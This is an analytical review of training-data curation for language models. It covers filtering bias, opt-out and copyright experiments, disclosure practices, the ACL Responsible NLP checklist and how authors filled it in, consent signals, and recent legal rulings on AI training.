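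The filters also flag different sentences as harmful. A second classifier, also used on real training data, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. This supports Rogers's point that an automatic filter still relies on somebody's definition of harm.

The study counts only people who are mentioned in a text and are well known enough to have an entry in the database. Rogers was at least as concerned with who wrote the text. A filter could treat famous women fairly and still remove most of what ordinary women write, and these figures would not show it.

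### The cost of leaving out opted-out and copyrighted text

Consent gives developers another reason to leave text out, but doing so may make their models worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) estimated how much worse in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may collect, and since mid-2023 many publishers have used it to turn away AI companies. Fan and colleagues took a large web dataset and removed every site that had opted out by January 2025, even if it had allowed crawling when the pages were collected. The filtered dataset had 8% fewer tokens.

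They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one on the full data and one on the reduced set. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8 and the other 42.5. This is practically no difference, and without one of the tests the other model would lead by a similar margin. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining text, resulted in an average of 42.6.

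Losing news sites may do developers little harm because other sites republish the articles. After the opt-outs, the data still contained about three-quarters as many documents with passages matching *New York Times* articles as before. An opt-out therefore protects a publisher less than it seems to, and it also takes less from the developer.

Medicine was the exception. Fan and colleagues put the opted-out medical pages back late in a much longer training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, and scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. There was no clear gain after only 100 billion tokens. Detailed medical findings probably appear in fewer places than news does, which would fit O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why removing a few documents can keep a model from learning about a subject.

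Larger projects have since followed similar rules. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied the same January 2025 opt-outs to text in 1,811 languages and also removed personal information and toxic content. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a stricter dataset, with 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under an open licence. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on this dataset performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing budgets. This shows that a usable model doesn't need unlicensed text, but the Llama models date from 2023 and are a modest standard now.

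English has plenty of spare text, so a smaller language is a harder test. Norwegian publishers had asked their government for compensation if developers trained on their books and newspapers, and the government asked the National Library of Norway to assess the material's value. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on a base set of 40 billion words and on an extended set of 82 billion that included the copyrighted works, used with the rights holders' consent. They also trained the base model further on particular kinds of text. The table shows the average change across 28 Norwegian tasks.

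| Text added to the base set | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Everything (extended set) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers mattered here, unlike in Fan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because fewer Norwegian sites repeat the same facts. The numbers probably overstate the value of copyrighted text itself, though. The extended set is twice as large, so its model was trained with less repetition. The models for single kinds of text were also trained for 10,000 steps longer than the base model they are compared with. The result for fiction reflects the choice of tests as much as the value of novels, because fiction made the model's writing more varied and few of the tasks reward variety.

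When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, the copyrighted text made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral 7B may have already been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little, or that it may have been trained on similar copyrighted text before. Nobody outside Mistral can check, because the company has not published its training data.

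After seeing the results, some rights holders asked to reinterpret older agreements that had put their newspapers in the base set. The team removed about a billion words and trained new models on the rest. These models performed as well as the earlier ones.

### Selection after five years of scaling

Rogers's 2021 description of models' weak language abilities is out of date. The best models of 2026 handle the grammar that troubled RoBERTa, write working software and follow arguments over very long texts. Her example of a worthwhile improvement, a sentiment classifier that copes with negation, is no longer very ambitious. Arguments for curation can no longer depend on the claim that models trained on huge amounts of text can't understand language.

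Rathi and Radford found that removing a subject from the training data had a stronger effect on larger models, so scale does not make the choice of text unimportant. An unfiltered model would need only about a thirtieth as much computing to predict medical text as badly as their largest models trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth as much to match those trained with token removal. The gap was narrower for smaller models. In the Norwegian result, by contrast, a model with more training gained less from good text. The two findings are compatible, because a bigger model can make up for missing text when similar text exists elsewhere, and a thorough filter removes that similar text too.

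Developers also still select their training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of what the company calls "diverse, curated, high-quality" data. That is hundreds of times as much text as the largest RoBERTa experiment used, yet the company credits "rigorous data curation" for part of the model's efficiency. It has separate procedures for web pages, code and scientific documents, and removes duplicates and text that overlaps with its tests. This is a developer's account of its own product and does not prove that selection caused the results, but it shows that a company with trillions of tokens available still considers selection worthwhile.

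But Beam's developers took care to keep text that teaches science, mathematics and programming, whereas Rogers wanted developers to ask whose language a dataset contains and to write down the answer. Developers of recent models report little about whose language their data contains. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. They covered only models that anyone can download, which excludes the closed models from the largest companies.

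The average score was 8.9 out of 24. For the 27 releases that offered a model's weights but little information about how the developers had built it, the average was 5.2. Of those 27 releases, 23 gave the size of the training data, two gave an adequate breakdown by language, and none gave one by subject or type of source. Disclosure is also not improving steadily. When Islam and Zaman compared each release with the one before it in the same family, the score fell in 11 cases and rose in six. Meta named the sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but its later reports include nothing equivalent.

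A low score means that the documents did not meet the criterion, and a developer may have done careful work without describing it. But an outsider could not write a proper data statement for most of these models. The 14 fully open projects scored much higher, averaging 16, and all of them released enough for others to reconstruct the data. None of them gave an adequate breakdown by language, but others could produce one from the data.

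## The checklist for responsible data use and how authors fill it in

Outsiders can rarely find out what training data a company used, but a conference can require the researchers who publish there to describe their data. Rogers and colleagues designed their 2021 checklist for this purpose and based it on five principles they thought most of the field accepted.

### Five principles and a conflict

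The first principle is to respect copyright and terms of use. Copyright applies automatically, and copyright law differs between countries. In 2021, according to Rogers and colleagues, researchers in Japan could publish a dataset based on Hemingway's works, but researchers in the United States could not. Websites also set terms of service, which people often accept without reading. A site may change its terms after a researcher collects the data but before the paper appears, and it is unclear which version then applies.

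The paper uses the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its standard for privacy. The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, even indirectly, and it can apply to researchers outside Europe. Anyone who processes such data needs a lawful basis and a stated purpose, and may not collect more data than the purpose requires or keep it for longer than necessary. Rogers and colleagues summarise this as a duty to get people's consent, which is too strict because consent is only one of several legal bases in the GDPR. The paper later discusses two others, the public interest and a business's "legitimate interest", which applies only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR also allows researchers, under certain safeguards, to reuse data collected for another purpose.

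Transparency means telling people who holds their data, why, and how they can get it corrected or erased. Reproducibility means giving other researchers the code and data they need to repeat an experiment. The last principle, "do no harm", requires researchers to record whose language they have collected and to consider how someone could misuse the data. They should also consider whether the dataset will preserve remarks that people later take back.

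Twitter's rules brought several of these principles into conflict. Researchers could share only the ID numbers of the tweets they had used, so anyone repeating a study had to download the tweets again. This protected users, because tweets they had deleted were missing from later downloads. But the dataset shrank as people deleted tweets, so nobody could repeat the original experiment exactly. Researchers also couldn't anonymise the data, since an ID number leads straight to the original tweet.

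### The seven items

The checklist has two items for papers that reuse existing data and five for papers that contribute new data. Authors complete it separately for each dataset and state where in the paper the details are.

| Data | Item | What the authors explain |
|---|---|---|
| Reused | Choice | Why they chose this dataset, given the alternatives and its known flaws |
| Reused | Compatibility | Whether their use fits its original purpose, licence and limitations |
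| New | Legal basis | Whether the data is in the public domain, its creators or copyright holders agreed, or something else justifies using it |
| New | Collection | How they gathered, labelled and filtered the data, and whether they paid people fairly |
| New | Safe use | Whom the data represents, what sensitive information it contains and what harm could result |
| New | Safe reuse | Whether the licence matches the conditions under which they got the data, and how they limit unsafe uses |
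| New | Ethics review | Whether an ethics review board approved the work, or why it did not need to |

Suppose a university team in Denmark scrapes 200,000 posts from a public forum where people with diabetes discuss their treatment, in order to train a model to spot side effects. The posts are not in the public domain, and the team has not asked anyone's permission, so its paper has to justify using them without consent. The checklist's example of a justification is research in the public interest under the GDPR, and the team could plausibly argue that its work qualifies. But that justification covers only privacy law. Rogers and colleagues recognise elsewhere that copyright is a separate matter, yet the checklist combines the two in one item, so a team could satisfy one law and overlook the other. Because the posts concern people's health, the team must also name an exception that allows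 it to include protected information.

The team then replaces the usernames with numbers. This gives little protection, since anyone can paste a sentence from the corpus into a search engine and find the original post. When people remain identifiable, the authors have to discuss the possible harm and how they would reduce it. They might share the posts only with researchers who sign an agreement, and paraphrase posts instead of quoting them. A model trained on the posts could also repeat some of them word for word, as GPT-2 did with its training text.

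Finally, the team releases its model under a licence that allows any use, and a company builds it into a paid health app. The team may have been able to use the posts only because European law relaxes some rules for research, an exemption the company could not have claimed. Rogers and colleagues call this a loophole. Under their checklist, nobody should deploy anything derived from research data, especially commercially, except as a research prototype. The team would therefore need a more restrictive licence, although the conference cannot enforce it once the paper is out.

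### Why ethics boards are not enough

In a debate after NAACL's 2021 business meeting, several researchers said ACL's ethics review was superfluous because US ethics review boards already covered the same issues. Rogers and colleagues encourage researchers to consult the board at their own institution but think the field also needs its own checklist. A board approves a plan in advance, but other researchers later need to read the reasoning to decide whether they can reuse the data. Some boards also lack legal expertise, and US boards are discouraged from considering the long-term effects of research.

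Researchers also rarely consult them. The paper cites a finding by Santy and others that less than 0.8% of NLP studies published since 2006 had sought approval, mostly for collecting or labelling data and rarely for scraping it. The figure doesn't show how many of the other studies needed approval, and a study that tests a new parser on an old dataset usually would not. Rogers and colleagues reply that more than 1% of papers clearly come from US institutions and relate to data collection. That is surely true, but not all of those papers would have needed approval.

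Rogers and colleagues' best argument is that standards differ between institutions. If a lax institution approved a study that disregarded privacy, ACL would need its own minimum standard to have grounds for refusing to publish it. But the checklist doesn't supply that standard, since, as they admit, it doesn't specify which data is sensitive, what pay is fair, or when researchers may use data without consent. They hoped that shared rules would develop faster once authors had to write down their reasons.

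### Adoption by ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) adopted much of the proposal within the year. Until then it had only encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. ARR's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a combined checklist that every author would have to complete. The NAACL 2022 program chairs and others developed it, drawing on the proposal by Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, an earlier reproducibility checklist and one from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Rogers advised on the first version and updated the checklist in October 2024.

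The ARR version covers much more than data, with five parts on limitations and risks, the use of data and code, experiments, human annotators, and AI assistants. In the 2021 proposal, authors confirmed that they had a legal basis for using the data, while in the ARR version they report whether they discussed its licence or terms of use. The legal basis and the problem of identifying people by search now appear only in ACL Rolling Review's guidance under broader questions, but the rule about research data is still part of a question.

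The question about consent is awkwardly placed in the part on human annotators and participants, along with the question about ethics boards. The diabetes team hired no annotators, so if it does not regard scraping as research with human participants, it can answer "no" to that part's opening question and skip both the consent and ethics board questions.

At first only the people running the review process saw the answers, although Rogers, Baldwin and Leins had wanted them published with each paper. Publication began with EMNLP 2025. ACL Rolling Review explained in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that this should help with transparency and might encourage authors to think harder about their answers.

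### The answers at EMNLP 2025

For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 3,214 checklists from the conference's main track and from Findings, its secondary track for accepted papers. They used a language model to extract the answers from the PDFs, then checked 2,911 entries by hand and found three errors. In the main track, 57.8% of the answers were "yes", 11.3% were "no" and the rest were "not applicable".

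Authors who answer "no" to a relevant question are supposed to give a reason. Of 2,074 such answers in the main track, 213 (about 10%) had no reason and 721 had one of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups as inadequate, about 45% in total, but acknowledge that length is a crude measure of quality. One of their examples, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as inadequate. Authors also had some reason to be brief, because NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* had told them they were "not expected to write long justifications". The blank answers are harder to excuse.

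Authors may also answer "no", which ACL Rolling Review calls "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, for example that they could not find a dataset's licence. A "no" is not grounds for rejection. Only submissions that systematically leave out reasons or section references face rejection without review. Many well-explained "no" answers would therefore be a sign that authors were using the checklist as intended.

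The "yes" answers may be a bigger problem. Magnusson and colleagues found that papers with more "yes" answers on the earlier reproducibility checklist were accepted at higher rates, so authors may feel safer answering "yes". Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the sections authors cited contained the promised information, but they noticed that some papers answered the question about risks by citing a limitations section, which sometimes covered only technical details.

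In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" to the opening question of a part of the checklist and "yes" to a question that depended on it. The rate in Findings was 18.1%. The abstract gives 6% for all checklists, which matches none of the paper's tables, so the higher figures are preferable. Most of the contradictions were in the part on data, code and models. Nearly every NLP paper uses at least one of these, so the mistake was probably the opening "no", and the more detailed answers may well be accurate. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form disable the dependent questions after a "no". That would prevent contradictions but could remove correct answers, so a warning would be safer.

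Their least secure claim is that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. They don't break the figure down. In the main track that would be about 960 papers, but they report only 223 "no" answers to this question in their analysis of justifications. The 53% therefore seems to include authors who answered "not applicable", which can be reasonable for basic research. Even a "no" means only that the paper does not discuss risks, not that its authors think there are none.

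Nobody yet knows whether the checklist changes how researchers work. To find out, someone would have to compare these papers with similar ones whose authors had no checklist. The authors who left blanks at EMNLP might have documented even less without the checklist.

### Consent for web-scale data

A research team could at least try to contact the members of one forum, but nobody can ask everyone whose words appear in a web crawl. In 2021, Rogers and colleagues left open whether posting something in public amounts to permission for any kind of research, or for training commercial models. They also left open what should happen when someone publishes data and later withdraws it.

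Meanwhile, many website owners have tried to refuse the use of their data. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the DataComp project. CommonPool contains captions and links to the images, so each user has to download the images themselves. Among samples from the 50 most common domains, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. The researchers also found watermarks on 106 of 955 random images and estimated that about 122 million samples carried some kind of copyright notice.

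Many sites had also used a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Among samples from sites whose file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. This did not stop people from downloading the same images through CommonPool, because their software does not identify itself as an AI crawler. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the standard download tool ignores robots.txt by default, although it follows tags on individual images.

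Some of these refusals may date from after DataComp collected the links in 2023, and a copyright notice alone doesn't show what the copyright owner thinks about AI training. But people are still downloading the images, so even a late refusal matters. CommonPool shrinks as links break, like a list of tweet IDs. By April 2025, about 21% of the links in its smallest version no longer worked. It protects people less than tweet IDs did, because the captions remain available after an image is gone.

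An opt-out does not always reflect the owner's wishes, either. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites under five European national domains and found that 0.7% to 3.8% opted out of AI training. Platforms and hosting companies had set many of these opt-outs by default, including 78% of those on Czech sites. On platforms that opted customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves.

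The law on training data was still unsettled in late 2026. EU law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this exception covers training language models. In November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the Court of Justice to treat the question as inadmissible, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The opinion is not binding, but it treats training as involving the reproduction of works. In the United States, the dispute is over fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Lee and colleagues note that courts accepted this defence for training by Anthropic and Meta, but the alleged use of pirated copies remained contentious. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected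 the defence for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes this as the first US appeals ruling on AI training. The ruling does not settle the question for language models, because the search engine did not generate new content.

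### Negotiating terms instead

In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026), Rogers and three co-authors have since proposed that the people and companies involved negotiate data attribution, which they define as acknowledging that a model used a particular work in some way to produce an output. They argue that no single scheme can suit everyone, since a novelist may want payment while an academic wants citations. For each use of a model, the parties would first establish who is affected, then negotiate what attribution should achieve, and finally agree on how to implement it. In fact-checking, for example, publishers might want exact quotations and a share of the revenue, while users would prefer free, simple answers.

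What they can agree on depends partly on the technology. The easiest option is for a company to acknowledge everything it used, which mainly requires its cooperation. It could also search for works that resemble an output, but a resemblance does not prove that the model relied on them. Measuring a work's actual influence is much harder. One proposal uses Shapley values, which divide credit by averaging how much a dataset improves a model when added to every possible combination of the others. Even 20 datasets have over a million combinations, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each. Other methods need less computation, but Wührl and colleagues report doubts about what these methods measure.

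They cite a Danish agreement as early evidence that negotiation can work. An organisation representing 99% of the country's news industry made a deal with ProRata, a company whose system retrieves news articles to answer questions. The publishers control which articles it may use, and on its website ProRata promises its partners half of the revenue. The deal suggests that a well-organised group can get better terms, although individual journalists may not share its interests. The case is also technically easy because a retrieval system can record which articles it fetched, while a language model keeps no such record of what it learned in pretraining.

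Companies also need a reason to negotiate. Wührl and colleagues recognise that even publishers have little bargaining power if a company can use their work without a licence. They also warn of "data laundering", the commercial use of data collected under non-profit auspices, a loophole the 2021 checklist tried to close. They expect creators to need collective action and regulation to get fairer terms, much as workers did to win labour rights. The people on the diabetes forum have no union to bargain for them, and many would not want credit, because a model that attributed an answer to one of their posts would lead its users to the person who wrote it.
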